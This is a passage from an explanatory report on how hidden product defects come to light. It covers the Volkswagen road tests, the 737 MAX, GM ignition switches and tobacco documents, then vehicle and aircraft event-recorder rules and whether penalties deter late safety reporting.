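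For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and in the hills. They also had results for two of the cars from the standard test, which California's regulator ran on rollers in its laboratory. The table compares emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, with the American limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

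| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | No result reported | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in the hills |

On these figures, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold starts could not explain the difference, because cold engines pollute more and the engines were warm for the road tests. The BMW met the limit in most of its road tests, which showed that a diesel could do so in ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

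Volkswagen blamed the high emissions on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The state regulator and EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why. In September 2015, after more than a year of denials, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's finding that the software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were affected in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year.

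The road tests worked because anyone can get a car and measure its exhaust. They showed that something was wrong, but only Volkswagen could readily explain why, and it did so when the regulators threatened its sales.

### External tracking: the 737 MAX

Aircraft broadcast their position and altitude, and the American company Aireon collects these signals by satellite. Aireon's data gave the FAA evidence about the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019 before anyone had read the flight recorders, which reached France for analysis on 14 March.

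AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA received preliminary data on 11 March but could not compare it properly with the more detailed record of the Lion Air crash. Some early information about how the crew had set up the aircraft suggested that MCAS might not be involved. On 12 March an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, the journalist David Shepardson reported. The agency grounded the aircraft the next day.

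The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence from the wreckage as well as tracking data, so Skift (2019) was not quite right to describe the grounding as the FAA's first to rely on third-party data alone. The tracking data was not wholly independent of the manufacturer either. Skift reported that Boeing had helped Aireon refine it, which the FAA said it could not do itself.

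The satellite tracks were available quickly, but they showed only that the two aircraft had moved in a similar way before crashing. They could not show that MCAS was responsible, or that Boeing had concealed the redesign of MCAS from the officials who set pilot training.

### Litigation discovery: the General Motors ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. Her parents sued General Motors, and their lawyer hired an engineer, Mark Hood, to examine the ignition switch. Cobalt switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags.

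Hood bought a replacement switch for about $30. It had the same part number as Melton's, but it took more force to turn, and inside he found a longer plunger and spring. Somebody had apparently corrected the fault without changing the part number. This had confused General Motors' investigators, who could not understand why later Cobalts had fewer airbag failures when their records showed no change to the switch.

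The family's lawyer could then use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to provide evidence. In April 2013 he questioned Raymond DeGiorgio, the General Motors engineer responsible for the switch, who denied under oath knowing of any such change. Documents from the supplier later showed that DeGiorgio had approved it in April 2006. He told an inquiry commissioned by General Motors that he did not remember approving it. The inquiry blamed incompetence and neglect rather than an organised cover-up, but in 2015 the company admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA.

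General Motors began recalling cars in February 2014, ten months after DeGiorgio's testimony. By then the Melton family had settled. Lawsuits can force out evidence that regulators have missed, as NHTSA missed the state trooper's report in 2007, but the lawyers' duty is to their client. A settlement may end their search for evidence, and courts often allow companies to keep the documents confidential.

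### Insiders: the Brown & Williamson papers

Discovery is also limited because companies can refuse to hand over communications with their lawyers. Only an insider may be able to reveal these. Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, an American tobacco company. He secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal papers while sorting them for lawsuits.

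Copies of Brown & Williamson's internal documents reached journalists, Congress and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, in the spring of 1994. The documents included a 1963 memorandum in which the company's chief lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994, the heads of Brown & Williamson and six other tobacco companies told Congress that they believed it was not.

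Brown & Williamson argued that Williams had stolen confidential legal papers. In 1995 a California court refused to make the university return its copies, and Glantz and his colleagues published an analysis that July. Williams had by then accepted money and a house from a lawyer suing the industry, which gave people reason to question his motives. But readers did not have to rely on his word, and the company had more or less confirmed that the papers were genuine by demanding them back. The papers might still have been misleading, because an insider can choose what to copy.

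### What outsiders needed

The table compares what each source required and how long it took.

| Source | Number of people exposed | The product itself | Legal power | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser records (Vioxx) | Needed | Not needed | None | 5 years from first sale |
| Australian registry (ASR hip) | Needed | Not needed | None | 3 years from first sale |
| GSK's trial register (rosiglitazone) | Needed | Not needed | A legal settlement | 8 years from approval |
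| Road tests (Volkswagen) | Not needed | Needed | Regulators' threat to withhold approval | About 6 years from first sale |
| Satellite tracks (737 MAX) | Not needed | Not needed | None | 3 days from the second crash |
| Lawsuit (General Motors) | Not needed | Needed | Compelled testimony and documents | About 10 years from first sale |
| Insider (Brown & Williamson) | Not needed | Not needed | None | 31 years from the memorandum |

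Health records and registries also need a harm that stands out from what would have happened anyway. As a rough guide, the number of extra cases must exceed twice the square root of the number expected without the product. If a product increases the risk by a fraction e, researchers need data in which the expected number of cases is at least:

expected cases = 4 ÷ e²

Graham and colleagues found a 34 per cent higher risk among Vioxx users than among former users. An increase of that size would be enough to arouse suspicion in a group with about 35 expected cases, which at the rate in the Kaiser study means following users for some 10,000 person-years. The conventional ASR hip's replacement rate was about 170 per cent above normal, so following a few dozen hips for five years might have been enough.

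Guidant's defibrillator fault would have been much harder to detect from death records. If 5 per cent of patients with a defibrillator die each year and the fault kills another one in 2,000, deaths rise by only 1 per cent. Researchers would need 40,000 expected deaths, or 800,000 patient-years, to detect that increase, and there were about 26,000 faulty units. No such search could realistically have found the defect, but a laboratory could have found it by opening the failed units, which Guidant had.

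These cases may make independent data look more reliable than it is, because they exclude dangers that no outsider found. Even a correct finding has little effect unless someone acts on it. Australia's registry flagged the ASR but had no power to stop surgeons from using it, and they continued to implant it for more than two years afterward.

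## Mandatory recorders and standard data formats

The outsiders in these cases had to search or sue for evidence after the harm had begun. Lawmakers can instead require manufacturers to fit event recorders, and can specify in advance what the recorders store and who may read them.

A recorder takes evidence out of the maker's sole control only if it meets five conditions. The maker must be required to fit it, it must store a fixed list of data, and that data must survive the accident. Other people must be able to obtain a tool that reads it. An independent investigator must also have custody of it, because a firm that collects the wreck can lose the recorder too. Airliner recorders meet all five conditions, but those in American cars still meet only some.

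### Airliners

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and control positions. Newer American airliners must record at least 88 kinds of measurement. The cockpit voice recorder keeps the crew's speech, radio calls and background sounds such as alarms. Each recorder's memory sits in an armoured capsule built to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and a month under 6,000 metres of water.

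Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, puts the country where an accident happens in charge of the investigation. Its investigators take custody of the recorders and may ask another country's laboratory to read them, as Ethiopia asked France. The countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can send representatives, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer. Boeing advised on both 737 MAX investigations. Investigators can hardly do without such help, but because they hold the recorders, they can check the manufacturer's explanation against the data.

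Within a month of the Lion Air crash, Indonesia published recorder data showing that readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 20 degrees while MCAS pushed the nose down. These general measurements were enough to reveal the fault.

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Authorities may release cockpit recordings for other purposes only if they decide the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future investigations. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing cockpit audio and bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. The reasoning is that pilots will speak more freely, and accept microphones in the cockpit, if the recordings are not meant to be used to convict them.

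That argument is a better reason to protect pilots than to protect manufacturers, but the restrictions did not prevent prosecutors from building a separate case against Boeing. The prosecutors relied on employees' messages because a flight recorder, though it can show what MCAS did, does not record what Boeing told the FAA about it.

### Toyota's single laptop

Cars had recorders for years before any American law governed who could read them. Toyota said it began fitting them to its American vehicles in 2001 and had them in every vehicle from the 2007 model year. By early 2010, it was recalling 8 million vehicles worldwide, and NHTSA had received reports linking 52 deaths to accelerator problems. The recorders might have shown which pedal the drivers had pressed, but Anderson and Robbins (2010) reported in *Toyota secretive on 'black box' data* that only one laptop in the United States could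 read Toyota's recorders. General Motors had licensed a reader that police or anyone else could use, and Ford, Chrysler and Nissan also allowed outsiders access, but Honda did not.

Toyota replied that it had always given recorder data to NHTSA, police and courts when they requested or ordered it. It said the laptop was a prototype, so it had to limit readings to the authorities. It therefore refused owners, bereaved families and their lawyers, but not the regulator. WardsAuto reported one specialist's claim that Toyota had been close to an agreement with a maker of crash-data readers, then backed out and said it would wait for a government requirement.

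Even when outsiders obtained a printout, they could not judge what was missing. After a crash in Texas that killed four people, the printout contained no information about the accelerator or brake, and a lawyer alleged that Toyota might have stopped collecting it to avoid disclosure. Toyota said such gaps arose because some of its recorders stored nothing from before the impact. NHTSA later noted that Corollas from 2005 to 2008 did record only post-crash data, but in early 2010 only Toyota could confirm this for a particular car. According to NHTSA, the family of a man killed in a Toyota Tundra in 2007 had kept the part containing the recorder but had to wait for Toyota's software before anyone could read it.

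Toyota gave NHTSA its first reader for Toyota event data recorders in March 2010 and had supplied ten by the time Automotive Fleet reported on the handover. The agency used the readers in 58 inspections of crashes that drivers or police had attributed to unintended acceleration. NHTSA (2011) published the printouts, including one from a 2007 Camry that hit a building while parking.

| Seconds before the trigger | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
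|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Brake | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Accelerator | Off | Off | Off | Off | Full | Full |
| Engine speed (rpm) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

The simplest explanation is that the driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. In one column, however, the engine had already sped up while the accelerator still read "off". A fault could have opened the throttle, but the recorder may instead have sampled the two values at slightly different moments, or the driver may have been pressing lightly. NHTSA explained that early versions of the Toyota software used to read the recorder showed the accelerator at only three levels, the lowest of which covered both "low" and "off". A later version displayed the pedal sensor's voltage, so investigators could learn more from the same kind of recorder.

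Investigators without the maker's documentation could also badly misread recorder data. NHTSA's *Background information regarding Toyota EDRs* (2011) warns that unused memory in some Toyota recorders contains default values of 78.3 miles an hour and 6,000 rpm, which look like readings from a serious crash.

NHTSA told members of Congress in August 2010 that 35 of 58 Toyota data recorders showed no braking before impact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010). This supported Toyota's view that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. In March, Toyota had called the recorders unreliable for reconstructing accidents, but by August its critics were also questioning them. Both sides had a stake in how much people trusted the data, which is a good reason to settle the format and means of access before a dispute begins.

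### The American rule

The federal rule on car recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, took full effect in September 2012. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) sets out its main terms. A recorder must store 15 items, including speed, braking, the driver's seat belt, the timing of the front airbags and the change in speed during the crash. The rule specifies the range, accuracy and resolution of each item so that investigators can compare data from different makes. The data must survive the standard front and side crash tests.

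Under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *Data retrieval tools*, the manufacturer must also make a tool for reading the data commercially available within 90 days of a model's first sale. It can license another firm to do this. According to *Crash Data Retrieval Tool* (2012), by February 2012 the German supplier Bosch was selling police, insurers and crash investigators a tool that read data from Toyotas and several American makes.

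But the rule applies only to cars that have a recorder, and no federal law requires one. NHTSA proposed a requirement in 2012 and withdrew it in 2019 because almost every new car already had a recorder. The agency estimated the share at 99.5 per cent for the 2021 model year. The lack of a requirement became a problem when the agency tried to improve the recorders.

### What five seconds can settle

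Part 563 originally required speed, braking and throttle readings twice a second for the last 5 seconds before a crash. In 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Suppose a driver going 30 miles an hour hits another car at a junction. She says she stopped at the stop sign, pulled away, felt the car surge and briefly pressed the brake.

| | 5 seconds, 2 a second | 20 seconds, 10 a second |
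|---|---|---|
| Readings of each item | 11 | 201 |
| Distance covered at a steady 30 mph | 220 feet | 880 feet |
| Distance between readings | 22 feet | 4.4 feet |
| Chance of missing a 0.3-second press of the brake | 40% | None |

The last row follows from the gap between readings. If a press is shorter than the gap and equally likely to begin at any moment, then:

chance of missing it = 1 − (length of press ÷ gap between readings)

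The shorter recording shows how fast she was going in the last few seconds and whether she braked for a sustained period, but it could miss a brief press between two readings. It would not show whether she stopped at the stop sign, because a car pulling away normally takes six or seven seconds to reach 30 miles an hour, longer than the recording covers. The longer recording would show whether the car had stopped. It contains no location, but an investigator could check that the stop was at the sign by adding up the distance travelled between the stop and the point of impact.

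Neither recording is certain to explain the surge. The rule lets manufacturers record either the throttle or the accelerator pedal, so the data may not show whether the throttle opened without the pedal being pressed. Even a recorder that stores both relies on the car's sensors, so a faulty pedal sensor would look like a foot on the pedal. The timing is also imprecise. A reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any time between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself, and the 2024 amendment left that tolerance unchanged.

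NHTSA based its choice of 20 seconds on a Virginia Tech study of drivers' actions before crashes and in ordinary traffic. To capture those actions in nine out of ten cases, a recorder needed 6 seconds when a car left the road, about 12 for rear-end crashes and 16 to 19 at junctions. The case for 20 seconds therefore rests mainly on the junction figures. General Motors argued that 8 seconds was enough.

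The study also found that 5-second recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 88 per cent of crashes in which the car left the road. The figure is probably too high, because the study counted the start as missed whenever the wheel was already turned in the first reading, as it would be on any bend.

### Why the extension will take until 2031

NHTSA first gave carmakers until September 2027 to comply. It estimated that the extra readings needed about 2.7 kilobytes of memory for two crashes. The industry objected that this figure greatly understated the work involved. General Motors already recorded 46 items before a crash and preferred to sample them all at the same rate. A recorder with more data to save may also need larger capacitors to keep it running after the battery fails. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, estimated the cost at $5.40 a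 vehicle, compared with NHTSA's estimate of $0.87 to $2.20.

The alliance also warned that some carmakers might switch their recorders off. NHTSA said in 2024 that it did not share this concern, but by May 2026 it had changed its mind. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) cites this risk as a reason for delay. It phases in the longer recordings from September 2028, and all new cars from large manufacturers must comply from September 2031. The campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety objected that this was more than ten years after the deadline Congress had set. The objections about design cycles may be sound, but carmakers could make this threat only because recorders are voluntary.

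### European and UN rules

The European Union has required recorders in all new types of car and van since July 2022 and in every new car and van since July 2024. EU law forbids designs that let anyone switch the recorders off. The technical requirements come from UN Regulation No. 160.

| | Airliners | Cars in the United States | Cars in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to fit a recorder | Yes | No | Yes |
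| Data | Dozens of measurements and cockpit sound | 15 items, 3 of them tracked through the seconds before the crash | 23 items from before the crash, plus others |
| Length before the crash | Hours | 5 seconds, rising to 20 | 5 seconds |
| Must survive | Severe impact, fire and deep water | Standard crash tests | Standard crash tests |
| Who can read it | Official investigators | Anyone with a commercial tool and legal access | Authorities, through a standard interface |
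| Who has custody | Official investigators | Usually the car's owner | Usually the car's owner |

The European recorder covers more kinds of data than the new American one will, but over a shorter period. European law also requires the data to be anonymous and lets national authorities use them only for accident research and analysis. Data held under these rules can help reveal a defect across thousands of cars, but they are less useful to a family trying to prove what happened in its own car.

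Automated driving also raises the question of who was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate device, the data storage system for automated driving. It records the time of events such as the lane-keeping system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. It does not have to store what the car's sensors detected, which was the information at issue in the case of Tesla's missing file. NHTSA declined to adopt a similar standard in 2026 because Congress had asked only for longer recordings, but it is taking part in UN negotiations that may produce one.

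### What recorders miss

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an American car's event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others can generally access it only with consent, a court order or under another legal exception, such as the one for research that does not identify the owner. This prevents the manufacturer from refusing access, but it gives control to someone who may have caused the crash. The act covers only the event data recorder, not necessarily the richer data that a modern car sends to its maker.

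Privacy was also an argument against longer recordings. In 2006, NHTSA reduced its proposed recording length from 8 seconds to 5, and the engineering body SAE International said privacy was one reason. NHTSA now answers that recorders store no personal details and continually erase their readings unless there is a crash.

Recorders can erase evidence by overwriting it. Part 563 requires a vehicle's recorder to lock its data after an airbag fires, but CustomsMobile's *Data capture* shows that it only has to keep data from two lesser events. On the Toyotas that NHTSA examined, hitting a kerb or pothole could create a new entry and erase the oldest. An aircraft voice recorder also lost evidence after the 2024 Alaska Airlines door-plug accident, because nobody stopped it before its two-hour loop recorded over the event. Congress required 25-hour voice recorders later that year.

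Some accidents never trigger a car's recorder. Under Part 563, a crash triggers it only if an airbag or similar restraint fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 0.15 seconds. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian and carries them along, its speed falls by about one twenty-first. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would slow by about 2.4 kilometres an hour, and it would have to be travelling at nearly 170 to reach the threshold. The rule would therefore probably not have preserved any data from the Cruise crash in San Francisco. Insurance researchers suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording, but NHTSA considered this outside the scope of its amendment.

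Part 563 does not require recorders to log whether a driver-assistance system was on. The National Transportation Safety Board told NHTSA that fully understanding crashes involving these systems would require more data than the rule provides. Many carmakers voluntarily record more, but they choose which extra data to keep.

Congress ordered the study that led to the longer recordings in 2015, and the deadline for every large carmaker to comply fully is 2031, 16 years later. Anyone who specifies a recorder for automated cars or AI agents has to guess which events will matter after a similar delay.

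## Penalties for late or incomplete reporting and whether they deter

Recorders store only the events their designers foresaw, so regulators still need firms to report the rest. They usually threaten penalties to get firms to report. Since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), economists have usually analysed such threats by comparing the offender's gain with the likely penalty.

### When silence pays

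A firm that cares only about money will stay silent if:

gain from silence > chance of detection × penalty

If reporting a defect would cost a carmaker $200 million in repairs and lost sales, and the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the defect otherwise, the penalty must exceed $1 billion ($200 million ÷ 0.2) to make reporting the cheaper choice. In 2014, when General Motors recalled cars over its ignition switch, NHTSA could fine a carmaker at most $35 million for a related series of violations. Even if detection were certain, that fine would be less than the $200 million the carmaker in this example would gain by not reporting.

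This assumes that the firm keeps its gain after detection. Regulators usually insist on the recall anyway, so the firm pays the $200 million as well as the penalty, and the threshold falls to $800 million. Sometimes the firm gains only a delay. Postponing a $200 million recall for a year is worth $16 million at 8 per cent interest, and a penalty above $80 million would deter it. NHTSA's maximum penalty is now above that amount, though it was not in 2014.

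The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)'s *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2004) set the maximum fine for a related series of consumer product violations at $1.825 million. Congress raised the limit sharply in 2008, and by January 2012 it was $15.15 million, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Maximum Civil Penalties Rising Jan. 1* (2011). NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2006) raised the limit for vehicles to $16.375 million. The last column of the table shows 20 per cent of each limit.

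| Limit for a related series of violations | Amount | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products, 2005 | $1.825 million | $0.4 million |
| Consumer products, 2012 | $15.15 million | $3.0 million |
| Consumer products, 2026 | $17.15 million | $3.4 million |
| Vehicles, 2006 | $16.375 million | $3.3 million |
| Vehicles, 2014 | $35 million | $7.0 million |
| Vehicles, 2026 | $139.4 million | $27.9 million |

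eCFR's *Civil and Criminal Penalties*, the government's online text of the vehicle rules, allows fines of up to $27,874 per vehicle, so a carmaker reaches the limit for a series of violations at 5,000 vehicles. A recall can cover millions, so the fines could be far larger without that limit. The limit for knowingly submitting false information that the firm has certified as accurate is about $1.4 million. That is 1 per cent of the limit for not reporting at all, although prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for false statements.

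These amounts did not rise with inflation in 2026. Stars Hazmat's *PHMSA Civil Penalty Amounts Will Not Increase for 2026* (2026) explains that a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price index that the adjustment requires.

Fines are only part of what a firm risks. If detection would also bring $500 million in extra damages and lost sales, the fine in the example needs to exceed only $300 million. But these losses deter concealment only if they result from the concealment. Customers may avoid a brand because of the recall itself, which gives the firm a reason to stay silent. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that firms caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. Those firms had deceived their investors, however, and a carmaker's customers may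 be less attentive.

### What firms have paid

In May 2014, General Motors paid the maximum penalty of $35 million, roughly two hours' revenue, for failing to report the ignition-switch defect on time. In a 2015 deferred prosecution agreement, it accepted that it had kept the defect from NHTSA for about 20 months, and forfeited $900 million. It also paid about $595 million through a victims' compensation fund.

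Over 11 years, Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its early-warning filings to NHTSA and reported 1,144, or about two in five. It blamed data-entry and coding errors and too narrow a reading of the rule. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million in two maximum fines, one for omitting those claims and the other for not reporting warranty claims.

Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty in November 2024, after NHTSA found that the company had been too slow to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras and had given incomplete information about recalls. Only $65 million was due immediately. Ford was to spend another $45 million on its own safety systems, such as better data analysis, and NHTSA deferred the remaining $55 million on condition that Ford complied.

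The table compares these penalties with others for late, incomplete or false reporting. Revenue figures are approximate and are from the year of the penalty or close to it.

| Firm and year | Delay | Civil limit per series | Penalty | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2014 | About 20 months | $35 million | $35 million | $156 billion |
| Honda, 2015 | Up to 11 years | $35 million | $70 million | $110 billion |
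| Takata, 2015 | About 6 years | $35 million | $70 million, and up to $130 million more | $6 billion |
| Ford, 2024 | NHTSA announced no figure | $136 million | $165 million | $185 billion |
| Cruise, 2024 | About a month | $136 million | $1.5 million civil, $0.5 million criminal | $187 billion (General Motors) |
| Guidant subsidiary, 2003 | About 18 months | $1 million | $92.4 million, mostly criminal | $3.7 billion (Guidant) |
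| Guidant, 2011 | Up to 3 years | $1 million | $296 million, criminal | $7.8 billion (Boston Scientific) |
| Gree, 2021 | At least 6 months | $15.15 million | $91 million, criminal | $29 billion |
| Clorox, 2026 | No figure announced | $17.15 million | $14.15 million | $7 billion |
| Boeing, 2021 | About 2 years | Criminal case | $243.6 million | $58 billion |

For medical devices, the law caps the total civil fine for all violations in one proceeding, and the cap is adjusted for inflation. Civil fines have therefore mattered little to device makers, and Guidant's heavy penalties came from criminal cases. Criminal cases require stronger proof and can take years. Guidant was sentenced more than five years after its recall.

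The recent consumer-product penalties are close to the limit. In August 2026 Johnson Health Tech, a maker of exercise equipment, agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to promptly report a treadmill defect that had injured more than 70 people. Clorox's penalty, for not reporting bacteria in cleaning products, equaled about 17 hours of the company's sales. *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2026) describes these penalties as two of the largest settlements in the commission's history.

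Welch's bill would remove the limit on penalties for a related series of violations and raise the basic limit for each violation from $100,000 to $250,000. It would also have the limits adjusted for inflation every year, whereas the commission now adjusts them every five years. The next schedule is due by 1 December 2026, according to the copy of the statute on govinfo.

### The Gree executives

Prison may be a stronger threat than a fine, because the executives who decide to stay silent rarely pay the company's penalty themselves. In the United States, the Chinese manufacturer Gree sold millions of dehumidifiers that could catch fire. Recall notices linked them to more than 450 fires. According to prosecutors, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, two executives of Gree's American business, received several reports of the defect in September 2012. CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty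 dehumidifiers* reported that the two kept selling the machines for at least six months before informing the commission.

In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report the defect and of conspiring to defraud the commission. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Their personal fines were only $5,000 and $12,000. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

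Two Gree affiliates had settled earlier, agreeing in October 2021 to pay a $91 million penalty and compensate fire victims who had not yet received compensation, according to Jones Day's *Landmark Enforcement Under US CPSA Leads to Sentencing of Corporate Executives* (2025). The penalty was six times the civil limit in force at the time of the delay.

The prison sentences probably got the attention of other executives. But they came nearly 13 years after the first reports of the defect, and nobody had faced such a prosecution in the half-century since Congress passed the law. An executive in 2012 would have had little reason to expect prison. The risk of prison may not have risen much since, given that a jury acquitted Boeing's former pilot and that Takata's indicted executives had not stood trial by late 2023.

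### Credit for firms that report themselves

A regulator can also encourage firms to report their own offences by reducing the penalty for those that do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed a scheme in which offenders who confess pay less than those the authorities catch. In the earlier example, a silent firm faces a 20 per cent chance of a $1 billion penalty, or an expected penalty of $200 million. The regulator could charge firms that confess slightly less than $200 million. Confessing would then be cheaper on average than staying silent, but a firm considering the offence would still expect to pay almost $200 million for it.

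Kaplow and Shavell identified two advantages of self-reporting. The authorities save the cost of finding offenders who confess, and those offenders pay a known penalty instead of risking a ruinous one. The second advantage matters only if the offender dislikes risk, as an executive whose career is at stake probably does.

The discount for confessing has to match the real chance of detection. If that chance is 2 per cent, a firm facing a $1 billion penalty will confess only if confessing costs less than $20 million. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme also fits product defects imperfectly, because a confession brings a recall as well as a fine. Under the 2014 fine limit of $35 million, a firm that hides a defect requiring a $200 million recall, with a 20 per cent chance of detection, faces an expected cost of $47 million. Reporting the defect costs $200 million even if the regulator waives the whole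 fine. Leniency cannot make reporting cheaper than silence unless the penalties for silence are large.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied an EPA programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. This is some evidence that firms disclose under pressure, although the violations concerned pollution rather than product safety.

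Under the vehicle rules, a person who corrects a false or missing report within 30 days can avoid the special criminal penalties for misleading NHTSA about safety defects, unless they knew at the time of the violation that it would lead to a death or serious injury. The agency must receive the full correction within those 30 days, according to the eCFR. That may be enough time to correct an impulsive lie, but Honda's omissions had accumulated for 11 years. When NHTSA sets a civil fine, it can also consider how quickly the firm investigated the problem, but the rules don't guarantee a specific reduction.

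### A reporting law without fines

The best evidence on compliance comes from clinical trials. A 2007 law requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the main measurements. Offenders face a public notice, the loss of federal grants and a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. If the results are still missing 30 days after a notice, the fine can grow by up to $10,000 a day.

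In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre identified 4,209 trials across the whole registry whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted 40.9 per cent of these on time and another 22.9 per cent late, leaving 1,523 trials without results. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018. After adjusting for other features of the trials, companies' odds of posting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The American government had the worst record, posting 31.4 per cent of its results on time.

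DeVito and colleagues attributed poor compliance to the apparent absence of enforcement. By April 2026, FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. That is about 18 preliminary notices a year. If each concerned one trial, the sponsor of a trial in the 2019 backlog had roughly a one in 85 chance each year of receiving even a warning about it. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that FDA also refused a petition to impose fines, citing its discretion.

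Anyone can see that a result is missing, but sponsors could ignore the deadline because they were unlikely to be punished. A calculation of deterrence should therefore use the chance of punishment, which can be close to zero even when everyone can see the violation.

Yet the calculation does not explain why most sponsors reported. Some evidence suggests that a legal duty raises reporting even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the registry for 46 per cent of the trials it examined, and compared this with 77 per cent in a separate study of trials covered by American mandates. The two groups probably differed in other ways, because the law applies mainly to trials of regulated products at later stages of testing.

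*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, a before-and-after study of trials behind approvals of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions, found a much bigger change. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that the 2007 law did not cover, and for all 41 that it did. These sponsors were dealing closely with FDA and had approved products to protect, two reasons to comply that many sponsors in DeVito and colleagues' study lacked.

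In the latest official count, FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of trials that were highly likely to fall under the law, and on 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The missing share was similar in 2019, at 36.2 per cent, and the difference does not establish an improvement. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that FDA did not say which period it had examined. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that FDA sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

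### Do fines make recalls faster?

The evidence on product defects is much weaker. Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, nearly three times the 2013 total, and Honda disclosed its unreported claims five months after General Motors' fine. Both facts are consistent with deterrence, but congressional hearings, the Takata crisis and intense press coverage could also explain them. The rise in recalls also does not show that firms reported each defect sooner.

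*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) found that the stock market punished carmakers for delaying recalls, and that firms took longer to recall products with more severe problems, the opposite of what a regulator would want. The study did not test the effect of fines.

No good study appears to have isolated the deterrent effect of reporting penalties for vehicles, devices or consumer goods. A researcher would need to know when each firm first learned of each defect, both before and after a change in penalties. Firms hold that information, and it usually becomes public only when they are caught, so a sample of known delays leaves out the ones that were never detected.

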